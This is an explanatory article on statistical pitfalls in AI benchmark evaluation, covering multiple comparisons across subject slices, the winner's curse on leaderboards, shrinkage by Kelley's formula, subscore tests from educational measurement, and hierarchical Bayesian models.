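Some benchmarks give much steadier scores. *Jais 3* (2026) reports running an Arabic-language model three times on each test. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, and the largest tests were the steadiest. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) reports similar stability on a small benchmark. Ten models repeated 28 physics-software tasks five times, and the standard deviation of a model's score averaged 1.3 points.

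That steadiness could easily make the scores look more precise than they are. If 28 independent tasks are each scored right or wrong and the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is 8.7 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty would come from the choice of tasks, so rerunning the same 28 would show little of it.

Evaluators make a similar mistake when they count repeated answers as new questions. Five runs on 20 questions produce 100 answers but still cover only 20 questions. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling five runs this way made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for performance on new questions. For performance on only the questions tested, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because they included differences in difficulty as if those were due to chance.

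Averaging repeated answers helps more when two models are compared on the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out, and luck in the answers makes up a larger part of the remaining noise. Wang found this pattern across most of the benchmarks he studied. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models that each score about 50% need to differ by about 11 points before the gap is significant. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

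## How searching many slices produces a striking one

The evaluators in the invented report picked out contract law and astronomy after seeing the 50 scores. Their model has only a 1.2% chance of a perfect score on any one slice, but it has 50 slices on which to get one.

### The arithmetic of 50 scores

If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one perfect score among the 50 is 1 − (1 − 0.0115)⁵⁰, or 44%. The chance of at least one score of 60% or lower is 1 − (1 − 0.0321)⁵⁰, or about 80%. Both happen in the same test about 35% of the time. If 100 teams tested models like this one, each with its own 1,000 items, about 35 of them could report both results, but in different subjects from team to team.

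More generally, suppose an evaluator makes *m* comparisons, each with a probability α of producing a false positive. The expected number of false positives is *m*α. This holds even if the comparisons are related to each other, because averages always add up. If they are independent, each one avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α, and all of them do so with probability (1 − α)^*m*. Therefore

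chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^*m*

At the conventional 5% significance threshold, 50 comparisons produce 2.5 false positives on average and a 92% chance of at least one. Fourteen comparisons are enough to make a false positive more likely than not. Each of the invented model's 50 slices has a 4.4% chance of scoring either 100% or no higher than 60%, which gives 2.2 false positives on average.

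There can be far more comparisons than things to compare. Understanding Uncertainty's *What are the chances?* gives the example of 20 people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random. Any two people have a 1/100 chance of matching, but 20 people make 190 pairs, so there are 1.9 matches on average. Similarly, 50 slices make 1,225 pairs. An evaluator who reports that the model is better at astronomy than at contract law has picked one of 1,225 possible contrasts. Testing all of them at the 5% level would give about 61 false positives.

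More comparisons also make the most extreme result more extreme. On a bell curve, the chance of landing more than *z* standard errors above the average falls roughly as e^(−*z*²/2). The highest of *m* results tends to lie where this chance is about 1/*m*, which gives *z* ≈ √(2 ln *m*). This formula gives somewhat high values for small *m*. On average, the highest result is actually 1.5 standard errors above the average for 10 results, 2.2 for 50 and 3.0 for 500.

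Scores on 20 items don't quite follow a bell curve, but the exact figures for the invented model show the same slow growth:

| Scores compared | At least one perfect score | At least one score of 60% or lower | Average of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.2% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 28% | 66% |
| 50 | 44% | 80% | 58% |
| 500 | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 50% |

If a model has no weak subjects, the lowest of its 50 scores averages 58%. A score of 60% in contract law is therefore slightly better than the typical worst score for such a model.

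The last row describes ten such models tested on all 50 slices, assuming their results are independent. On average, about 6 of the 500 scores are perfect and 16 are 60% or lower. A colored table of models against subjects would have about 22 striking cells, even though every model is equally good at every subject.

Dividing the items into smaller slices increases the number of comparisons and makes each one noisier. If the evaluators had divided the same 1,000 items into 10 slices of 100, the standard error of each score would have been 4 points, and the lowest score would have averaged about 74%.

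### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from medicine. In the 1980s, the ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. A randomly chosen half took aspirin for a month, and the rest took dummy tablets. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin had died of heart attacks, strokes and related causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 given dummy tablets. Aspirin cut the odds of such a death by 23%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

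*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) divided its patients by astrological sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9%, with a standard error of 13 points. Among patients born under the other signs, it cut the odds by 28%, with a standard error of 5 points.

A table from the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group at Oxford gives the number of deaths behind these percentages. Among the Geminis and Libras, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without it. For the other signs, the table lists 564 and 869, but 564 must be a misprint for 654, because the aspirin group had 804 deaths in total.

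If the researchers had picked Gemini and Libra before the trial, the gap between these patients and the rest would have had a p-value of roughly 0.002, which most people would call strong evidence. But the 12 signs make 66 pairs, so someone who searched all of them would find a gap this wide by chance in up to one trial in seven or eight. Someone who also tried single signs and groups of three would find such a gap more often.

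According to a later account, SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, the journal's editors or reviewers had asked for results in subgroups such as men or older patients. Richard Peto, one of the trial's leaders, objected to this kind of searching. He and his colleagues eventually agreed to include the subgroups, but they put the star signs first.

Two of the medical subgroups gave results about as odd as the astrological ones. Aspirin seemed not to help patients with diabetes or patients who had already had a heart attack. The trial's researchers did not believe either result. A different trial had suggested that aspirin does help people with diabetes, and in ISIS-2 aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks among patients with an earlier one (38 of 1,454, against 66 of 1,483 without aspirin). Doctors could easily have come up with a biological explanation for either exception, and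 some patients might then have gone without a drug that would have saved them.

The star-sign result shows that chance can produce a gap of this size even in a large and careful trial, but not that every such gap is due to chance. We have no reason to expect aspirin to work differently for Libras, but a language model could well be worse at contract law than at astronomy.

### The winner's curse

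Suppose the evaluators in the example write 20 new contract-law questions and test the model again. The new score will average 80%, the model's true accuracy, and has a 97% chance of exceeding 60%. The astronomy score will also average 80% on new questions. Both new scores will probably be closer to 80% than the first two, even though the model has not changed, because the evaluators picked the first two for being far from 80%.

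This effect is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil field is often the one who overestimated its value the most. It applies at both ends of a ranking, so the best slices look better than they are and the worst look worse.

A developer could mistake the return to 80% for progress. If it trains the model on extra legal texts after the first test, new questions will show an average gain of 20 points even if the training did nothing. Rerunning the old questions would not reveal the role of chance, because the luck in the choice of questions would remain. In a real benchmark, where some subjects are harder than others, extreme scores move only part of the way back to the average.

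In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse for the leading models on 14 benchmarks and benchmark sections. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the new leader's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They scaled this excess down because smaller sets are noisier. They estimated that the leaders' scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high.

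On LiveBench, one of the benchmarks studied, the leader's score across all 318 tasks was only about 0.1 points too high. The overstatement was larger for the leader in each category, at 1.1 points on the 128 coding tasks, 1.9 on the 140 language tasks and 3.9 on the 50 instruction-following tasks. The overall figure was smaller partly because it covered more tasks and partly because the overall leader was well ahead of its rivals, so its position depended little on luck. The overstatement was also small, at 0.2 points, on a set of 114 customer-service tasks about telecoms, where the best model scored 98.25%.

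On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

They checked their method by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The leaders' scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.73. The winner's curse is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on the whole, so readers of the full rankings should expect an uncorrected gap smaller than 2.38 points.

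People also search for the best prompt, meaning the instructions that accompany each question. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to generate candidate prompts for 11 models and tested them on mathematics and law questions. The best candidate's reported score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Their own procedure, SIREN, repeatedly splits the questions into one part for weighting the candidates and another for scoring them. It came within 0.2 points of the reference.

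These figures probably exaggerate both the winner's curse and how well SIREN corrects it. The reference value is a weighted average over all the candidate prompts, and better prompts get only slightly more weight. A prompt that scores 35%, for example, gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. The best prompt's true score may therefore be higher than this average. SIREN uses the same weighting on the same data, so its estimate is bound to be close to the reference.

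In a more informative comparison, the researchers chose the best prompt on one part of the questions, scored it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than with the usual method. Even that gap may be slightly larger than the curse itself, because choosing on fewer questions tends to find slightly worse prompts. In a separate simulation, the overstatement grew with the number of candidates, as the formula for the highest of *m* results predicts.

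The winner's curse affects models' rankings as well as their scores. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. When the researchers varied which prompts were in the test, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the task.

The paper proposes publishing a set of plausible winners, built with a method called multiple comparisons with the best. Methods of this kind start with every model's score on every prompt. They repeatedly draw new samples of prompts from the test, keeping all the models' scores on a prompt together, and recalculate the gaps between models each time. They record the largest shift in any gap for each sample, then set the margin at the value that 95% of these largest shifts stay below. A model remains in the set unless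 another model leads it by more than the margin. The truly best model drops out only if chance shifts some gap by more than the margin, which happens at most about 5% of the time.

On six tasks, the resulting sets contained between 8 and 35 models. The test could not rule out any model in a set as the best, though the models may not have been equally good. Picking the wrong winner sometimes matters little, since the reported winner may be only a fraction of a point behind the best model. The same problem arises when identifying a model's weakest slice. The invented model has no weakest slice, but one or more of its 50 scores must still be the lowest.

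Another 2026 paper, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model ranked first. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would matter most, and removing votes at random would rarely change the leader, but the result shows how narrow the lead was.

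### Comparisons that readers never see

Readers of an evaluation report usually can't count the whole family of comparisons, because it includes the slices in the table and everything else the evaluators tried, or could have tried, before deciding what to publish.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents a case on Chatbot Arena, which let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. The paper's conference abstract reports that one company tested 27 versions before publishing a model that took second place. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, as the paper discloses.

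To test how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference was not unusual. But a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one.

If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is a little under 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above its true level on average. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so part of the gain from picking the top scorer would have come from real differences in quality. The paper reports inconsistent figures from its simulation of choosing among different versions. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary of the same section gives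 about 100 points from testing 10.

Evaluators can enlarge the family of scores without secret testing. In the invented example, using three prompts and two marking rules would turn one model's 50 scores into 300. On average, about ten of the 300 would be 60% or lower. If the evaluators publish results for only one prompt and one marking rule, readers see 50 scores and can't tell how they chose that prompt and rule.

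A looser definition of a striking result also makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. If the evaluators would have called any score of 95% or higher a strength, the chance of finding at least one rises from 44% to 97%. If they would have called any score of 65% or lower a weakness, the chance of finding at least one rises from 80% to 99%.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller called this "multiplicity of endpoints" in a 1989 paper on coincidences. In their summary, reproduced in MacTutor's *Diaconis papers*, the term covers the many outcomes that would have seemed surprising, including near matches that people count as exact. They list three other sources of coincidences that have no apparent cause: hidden causes, the way people notice and remember events, and the "law of truly large numbers", which holds that almost any outrageous event will happen given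 enough opportunities.

Coincidences are much more likely when near matches count, as birthdays show. A group needs 23 people for an even chance that two share a birthday. If birthdays one day apart also count, 14 people are enough, as Peterson (1998) notes in *Birthday Surprises*. Fourteen people make only 91 pairs, compared with 253 for 23 people, but each pair has three ways to match instead of one.

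Moving a cut-off can change which subgroup has a significant result. The EBCTCG table shows that in ISIS-1, an earlier heart-attack trial, the drug atenolol cut deaths on the first two days by 71% among patients born under Leo, and that no other sign had a significant result on its own. When the researchers counted deaths over eight days instead, only patients born under Scorpio had a significant benefit.

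An evaluator can search many slices even if she runs only one test. She might look at the scores, see that contract law is low, and test only that slice, getting a p-value of 4.4%. But she would have tested another slice if it had been lowest, and as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*, a p-value is correct only if the test would have been the same whatever the data had been. For the invented model, an evaluator who tests only the lowest slice gets a significant result about 80% of the time.

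"The Garden of Forking Paths", a paper by Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, is named for the many choices that researchers could have made in an analysis if their data had been different. It describes a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it is about health care or about the military. An effect found only in men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect found only in women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researchers would need to run only one test, on whichever group showed the effect, and they could sincerely say that they had predicted the result.

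Gelman and Loken argue that people can be criticized for what they would have done with other data, because p-values also depend on results that did not occur, though they admit that such criticism seems unfair. They disagreed about this with the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported in 2011 that students could sense where an erotic picture was about to appear on a screen. Bem replied to critics that he had settled on this hypothesis beforehand. Gelman and Loken accepted his account of his motives, but pointed out that his theory could also have explained worse results for erotic pictures, or different results for men and women.

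The argument shows that the reported p-value is too low by an unknown amount. It can't show that a particular finding is false, because nobody can prove what a researcher would have done. Gelman and Loken add that the problem matters much less when real differences are large and the data are plentiful, but a slice with 20 items rarely provides enough data.

The family has no clear limit when evaluators define slices after reading the errors. Suppose they read the invented model's 200 wrong answers and notice that eight involve leap years. They then search the whole benchmark, find 20 questions about leap years, and report a score of 60%. The number 20 doesn't show how much they searched, because they might just as well have noticed questions about negative numbers, questions with three names or questions that end in "except".

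There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 items from 1,000, and more than 10²⁷ of them contain only wrong answers. Most of these sets have no natural description, but an evaluator who searches after seeing the answers needs to find only one that does. Reading a model's errors is still a good way to get ideas about the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, but the errors that suggested an idea are poor evidence for it.

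### When slices overlap

The formula for the chance of at least one false positive assumes independent comparisons, but slices often share items or measure nearly the same thing. In an extreme case, suppose the 50 slices are 10 slices each listed five times under different names. Only 10 comparisons are then independent, and the chance of at least one perfect score falls from 44% to 11%.

The expected number of perfect scores is still 0.58, because overlap does not change averages. Fewer tests produce any perfect scores, so each test with at least one has more of them on average. That average is 5.3 with the ten repeated slices, compared with 1.3 with 50 independent slices.

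Real slices fall between these cases. Statisticians sometimes describe them by an effective number of comparisons, which is the number of independent comparisons that would give the same chance of a false positive. In the example, it is 10 instead of 50. A low effective number makes a false positive less likely but more convincing when it happens.

Suppose the invented benchmark also has a slice of the 20 longest questions, and 15 of these are about contract law. If all eight of the model's contract-law errors are among those 15, its score on long questions is also at most 60%. The evaluators could report that the model is weak on both contract law and long questions. These findings would rest on the same eight wrong answers, even though they seem to support each other and together suggest an explanation.

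Averages across benchmarks have the same problem. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, combined 148 benchmarks into one ranking of models and then listed some of the benchmarks several times. When every entry counted equally, the copies added no new information but moved models by an average of 1.95 places. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced the average shift to 0.63 places.

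Overlap between models can be harder to notice. Ten models that take the same benchmark all answer the same 20 contract-law questions. If those questions happen to be harder than usual, most of the models will score badly. A single unlucky choice of questions could then explain what looks like repeated confirmation that language models are weak at contract law. Testing the models on 20 new questions could settle much of the doubt, while testing an eleventh model on the same questions would add little.

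## Whether a slice score says more than the total score

Few real models are like the invented one, whose 50 scores differ only by chance. Most were trained on more good writing about some subjects than about others, so their slice scores differ partly because their ability does. To judge a striking score, an evaluator needs to know how much of the spread between slices comes from differences in ability rather than chance.

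### Reliability and Kelley's formula

Now suppose the model's true accuracy varies between subjects. The average is still 80%, but the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so about two thirds of subjects have a true accuracy between 75% and 85%. Each slice still has 20 items.

The score on a slice is its true accuracy plus an error that comes from chance. Because the errors are unrelated to the true accuracies, the two variances add up. In squared percentage points, the true accuracies have a variance of 25 and the errors have a variance of about 79, so the scores have a variance of about 104. Reliability is the share of this variance that reflects real differences:

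reliability = variance of true accuracies / variance of scores = 25 / 104 ≈ 0.24

About three quarters of the variation between the scores is still noise, even though the subjects do differ. The evaluators would hardly notice the change from the scores alone, because the standard deviation rises only from 8.9 to 10.2 points. The share of variation that isn't noise is called reliability. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) lists equivalent definitions of it, including the correlation between scores on two versions of the same test. If the evaluators wrote 20 new items for every subject, the old and new scores would have a correlation of about 0.24.

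Reliability also gives the best estimate of a slice's true accuracy. Consider the straight line that predicts true accuracy from the score with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the scores. Since a score is the true accuracy plus an unrelated error, the covariance is just the variance of the true accuracies, and the slope is the reliability. The line passes through the average, so

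estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

This is Kelley's formula. For contract law, which scored 60%, it gives 80 + 0.24 × (60 − 80), or about 75%. For astronomy, which scored 100%, it gives about 85%. Moving scores towards the average in this way is called shrinkage. The result equals the average when reliability is 0 and the slice's own score when reliability is 1.

If the true accuracies follow a beta distribution, Kelley's formula is the same as adding 63 imaginary items to each slice, 80% of them right. Contract law then has 12 real and 50.4 imaginary right answers out of 83, which is again 75%. The reliability of a slice with *n* items is *n*/(*n* + 63), so it reaches 0.5 at 63 items and 0.8 at 252.

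The number of imaginary items depends on how much the subjects really differ. In the next table, the average stays at 80% and each slice has 20 items.

| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Standard deviation of scores | Reliability | Best estimate for a score of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.9 points | 0 | 80% |
| 2 points | 9.2 points | 0.05 | 79% |
| 5 points | 10.2 points | 0.24 | 75% |
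| 10 points | 13.2 points | 0.57 | 69% |
| 15 points | 17.1 points | 0.77 | 65% |

The estimate matters most for predicting future scores. If contract law's true accuracy were 60%, a new set of 20 items would have a 58% chance of scoring 60% or lower again. With a standard deviation of 5 points between subjects, the actual chance is about 12%. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, describe a similar way to estimate how consistently a test would pass or fail the same examinees, starting from either the raw score or Kelley's estimate.

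In the example, shrinkage cuts the typical error of the estimates from 8.9 points to 4.4, but Brennan warns that it biases estimates for unusual slices towards the average. A subject with a true accuracy of 65% would get an estimate of about 76% on average, over many sets of 20 items. Kelley's formula also gives a different estimate for each group that a slice belongs to, and the data do not determine which group is the right one. If the model averages 72% on legal subjects, an evaluator could shrink contract law towards 72% instead of 80%. With the same reliability, the estimate would fall from 75% to 69%.

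Evaluators also have to estimate the reliability. They can calculate the variance of the 50 scores and subtract the variance that chance alone would produce. The remainder is a rough estimate of the real variance, even with 50 slices. For a model with no real differences between subjects, it is negative slightly more than half the time, and in about 8% of tests it suggests a standard deviation of 5 points or more. When the standard deviation really is 5 points, about one test in eight gives zero or a negative number. A true variance can't be negative, and *Bayesian Inference and the Classical Test Theory Model I* gives special attention to negative estimates. An evaluator who gets one can reasonably conclude that the data show no sign of real variation, but not that none exists.

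### Haberman's test for subscores

Companies that test people have dealt with slice scores, which they call subscores, for much longer. Examinees who fail want subscores so they know what to study, and schools want them to decide what to teach. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed reporting a subscore only if it predicts the examinee's true subscore better than the total score does.

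The total score can measure ability in one subject better than the slice score for that subject, even though it mixes in other subjects. It rests on many more questions, so it contains less noise, and people who are good at one subject are usually good at others. If science and mathematics ability almost always go together, 120 questions across all subjects may measure someone's science ability better than 30 questions on science.

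Haberman compares each prediction with a baseline that gives every examinee the average. A prediction that removes 70% of the baseline's mean squared error gets a value of 0.70. A prediction from the subscore by Kelley's formula has a value equal to the subscore's reliability. A prediction from the total has a value of *r*² times the total's reliability, where *r* is the correlation between examinees' true subscores and their true totals. A subscore passes if the prediction from it has the higher value.

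*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies this to an American exam for future primary-school teachers, with 30 multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects. The table gives the value for each prediction and for a weighted average of the subscore and total score.

| Subject | From the subscore | From the total | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
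| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes. Dividing the third column by the total's reliability, 0.91, and taking the square root gives *r*, which is between 0.89 and 0.93 for all four subjects. Mathematics is no more distinct from the total than language arts is, but it passes because its score is more reliable.

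The module's invented examinee, Mary D. Poppins, got 12 of the 30 mathematics questions right, when the average was 19.4. Her total was 75, close to the average of 78.6. Kelley's formula uses her subscore to estimate her true mathematics score at 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4), or 13.1. The estimate from her total alone is 18.3, and the weighted average gives 14.4. So she is probably weak in mathematics, though a little less so than her score suggests. If her science score had been equally far below average, it would have been a poorer guide to her true science score than her total.

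Sinharay and colleagues also examined shorter subscores by splitting the mathematics and science questions into three forms, A, B and C, of similar difficulty, each with 10 questions per subject. Each of the several thousand examinees had answered all three forms. On form A, 6,035 of them scored 4 or lower in science, which would usually lead to extra science lessons. Of these people, 34% were no longer in the bottom quarter on form B, and 49% were no longer in the bottom quarter on form C.

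Profiles of strengths and weaknesses were even less stable. Of the 373 examinees who scored 7 in science and 5 in mathematics on form A, only 49% did better in science than in mathematics on form B. Of the 384 who scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, 68% again did better in mathematics, but some of that agreement would have occurred anyway because mathematics scores were higher in general. Across all examinees, the science score on form A had a correlation of 0.42 with the science score on form B and 0.50 with the total on form B, so the total was a better guide to someone's science score even though half of it was mathematics.

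These results are typical of educational tests. Sandip Sinharay surveyed 25 tests in use and found that 16 had no subscore that passed Haberman's test, though several of them reported subscores. The other nine averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, and even there only some subscores passed. Sinharay (2010) concluded from simulations in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* that subscores must meet strict standards of reliability and distinctness, with roughly 20 questions or more each and a correlation between true subscores below about 0.85. Weighted averages passed more often.

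An evaluator can apply the same test to AI models by treating each model as an examinee. Suppose models' true accuracies on contract law average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. A slice of 20 items then has a reliability of 0.66. If the total is almost free of noise, the slice score predicts true contract-law accuracy better than the total does only when the correlation between models' true contract-law accuracies and their true totals is below about 0.8. Twenty items are therefore enough only for a subject on which models rank quite differently from their overall ranking.

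Kelley's formula, as used above on the 50 slices of one model, compared the model's contract-law score with its scores in other subjects. A low score in contract law could simply mean that the questions are hard for every model. Haberman's test instead compares models on the same subject, so differences in difficulty between subjects don't affect the comparison.

### Do AI benchmarks measure separate abilities?

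Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in eight domains, including mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) asked whether HLE's domains measure different abilities. They used the 513 multiple-choice questions without images and kept the 29 models that had given usable answers to at least 95% of them. They then removed the 85 questions that no model got right, which left 428.

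The researchers treated each item as a point with 29 coordinates, one for each model, showing whether that model got it right. If some models were especially good at chemistry, chemistry items would have similar patterns of right and wrong answers and would lie close together. The researchers found the three main directions in which the points varied, and the domain labels explained 3.5% of the variation along them.

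That number means little unless we know what chance would produce. If the 428 items had been assigned to the eight groups at random, the labels would still explain about 1.6% of the variation on average. Sharma and colleagues simulated 500 sets of answers from models with a single general ability, using the difficulty of the real items. In these simulations the labels explained 3.1% on average, presumably in part because some domains are harder than others. The real figure would have to exceed 4.2% to count as evidence of separate abilities at the conventional 5% level. A quarter of the simulations gave a higher figure than the real data. Adding seven models with more missing answers raised the real figure to 4.3%, but the researchers did not run new simulations for the larger group.

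A negative result is informative only if the test would have detected separate abilities had they existed. The researchers therefore also simulated models with two or three separate abilities, each covering several domains, and varied the correlation between the abilities. The next table shows how often two of their four tests detected the separate abilities. One is the test of domain labels, and the other checks whether models rank in a similar order across domains.

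| Correlation between abilities | Domain labels | Model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80–97% |

The study makes clearly separate abilities unlikely, but it would usually fail to detect separate abilities that correlate at 0.9. Even with that correlation, if models' true accuracies in a domain have a standard deviation of 10 points, a typical model could be more than 4 points better or worse in that domain than expected from its other ability. By Sinharay's rule of thumb, though, a correlation of 0.9 is too high for separate scores to be worth reporting.

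The simulations also assumed that abilities follow broad groups of domains. After the removals, engineering had only 18 items, chemistry 22 and physics 26. A strength in chemistry alone could easily have gone unnoticed. The study covers about a fifth of HLE, and its results may not apply to questions that require a written answer.

Unlike the other three tests, one test gave evidence against a single ability. The median correlation between models' rankings in two domains was 0.43, whereas a single ability would have produced about 0.68. Only 0.6% of the simulations gave a figure that low. This is odd because the test of domain labels is more sensitive and would almost certainly have detected abilities distinct enough to explain the result. The models may have specific strengths that don't follow the simulated groups. The simulated models may also have been too easy to rank. Most of the real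 models had similar abilities and a few were far from the rest, but the simulation drew abilities from a bell curve with the same overall spread. That could have put larger gaps between the models in the middle and made their ranking too stable.

A second set of results seems to show much more variation between subjects. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) studied 15 models' answers to 100 questions from each subject, asked with 100 differently worded prompts. They calculated an interval of plausible ranks for each model by counting how many other models did significantly better or worse. If two of the other 14 models did significantly better and nine did significantly worse, the model's interval runs from third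 to sixth.

When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, each model had a distinct rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, several intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. When they treated the prompts as the sample, the ranking was clear again. They concluded that rankings vary more between subjects than between prompts.

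Variation between subjects isn't quite comparable with variation between prompts, because the prompts all use the same questions and so leave out the noise from choosing them. Suppose two models differ on 30% of questions, whatever the prompt. The gap between them on 100 questions then has a standard error of 5.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Even if one model were better by exactly the same amount in every subject, the observed gap would vary by about that much from subject to subject. Some of the apparent variation between subjects must therefore be luck in the choice of questions. Treating 100 wordings of one question as 100 separate observations also makes the standard error up to ten times too small.

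The results for individual subjects have a similar weakness. In clinical knowledge, several groups of models were clearly separate, but in virology almost all the models were statistically indistinguishable. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found the same contrast between high school macroeconomics and abstract algebra. Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU study found little or no difference between models, by its criterion, in 27 of the 57 subjects. But under the 30% assumption, a gap between two models in a single subject would need to be about 11 to 16 points to be significant after correcting for the comparison of each model with 14 rivals, so models that are statistically indistinguishable on 100 questions are not necessarily equally good.

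The results on HLE and MMLU can both be right, because a single ability can produce different gaps in different subjects. Suppose a strong model's odds of answering correctly are always three times a weaker model's. In a subject where the weaker model gets 50% right, the strong model gets 75%. In an easier subject where the weaker model gets 90%, the strong model gets 96%. The gap is 25 points in the first subject and 6 in the second, even though neither model has a particular strength in either subject. Faulty or ambiguous questions could also make a subject poor at separating models.

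A reversal, where one model is clearly better than another in one subject and clearly worse in a different one, would be better evidence of separate abilities. Evaluators could also split the questions in every subject into two random halves. In each half, they would subtract the model's average and the subject's average from every score and add back the overall average. The remainder is how much better or worse the model did than expected from its general ability and the subject's difficulty. If the remainders reflect more than chance, they should be similar in both halves, and the correlation between the halves would show how reliable they are. The MMLU data include every model's answer to every question, so evaluators could do this without rerunning the models.

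### Hierarchical models

Kelley's formula handles one model and one set of slices, but evaluation reports usually compare several models on slices that differ in size and may belong to larger groups. Hierarchical statistical models extend shrinkage to such data in four steps.

1. The number of right answers in a slice follows a binomial distribution with true accuracy *p*.
2. The model works with the log-odds of *p*, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or 0 for 50% and 1.39 for 80%. Log-odds can take any value, so adding effects together never gives an accuracy below 0 or above 100%.
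3. The log-odds for each slice are a sum of effects. With several AI models, a natural choice is an overall level, an effect for each model's ability, an effect for each slice's difficulty, and an effect for each combination of model and slice.
4. Each kind of effect comes from a bell curve with its own standard deviation, which the analysis estimates from the data along with the effects.

The last step shrinks the slice scores toward the average. If the scores differ only slightly more than they would by chance, the estimated standard deviation is small and the analysis pulls every score close to the average. If they differ a lot, it barely changes them. Scores for small slices move further than those for large ones because they carry less information. Kelley's formula shrinks scores in the same way, but with one kind of effect and a reliability that is already known.

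A model's unusual strength or weakness on a slice appears in the effect for that combination of model and slice. If contract law is hard for every model, the slice's difficulty accounts for the low scores, and they don't count as a weakness of any particular model.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind, built by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The paper describes it as a Bayesian method that still works with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. Small samples are common because a single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to the institute's *HiBayES* page.

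Their first example uses large slices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the framework estimated its accuracy at 47% and 84%, with 95% intervals of 44–49% and 83–85%. Pooling all the questions would give a total of about 78%, since most of them test reasoning. The framework instead puts overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two domains. Before shrinking a slice's score towards the total, an evaluator has to choose one of these totals.

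The next example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. GPT-4o was better on DS-1000, a test of data-science programming, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Ordinary significance tests found the same differences. With so many questions, the reliability is close to 1, so shrinkage barely changes the scores.

Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional error bars are too narrow, but their figures don't support this. They compare bars showing one standard error with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide. For the coding questions, the usual 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs. They also say that two results are equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, but that rule fails for small slices. With a standard deviation of 5 points between subjects, the shrunken interval for contract law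 runs from about 65% to 84%, and the interval for the model's total lies inside it. Contract law may not be an average subject, though, because its true accuracy could be 68%.

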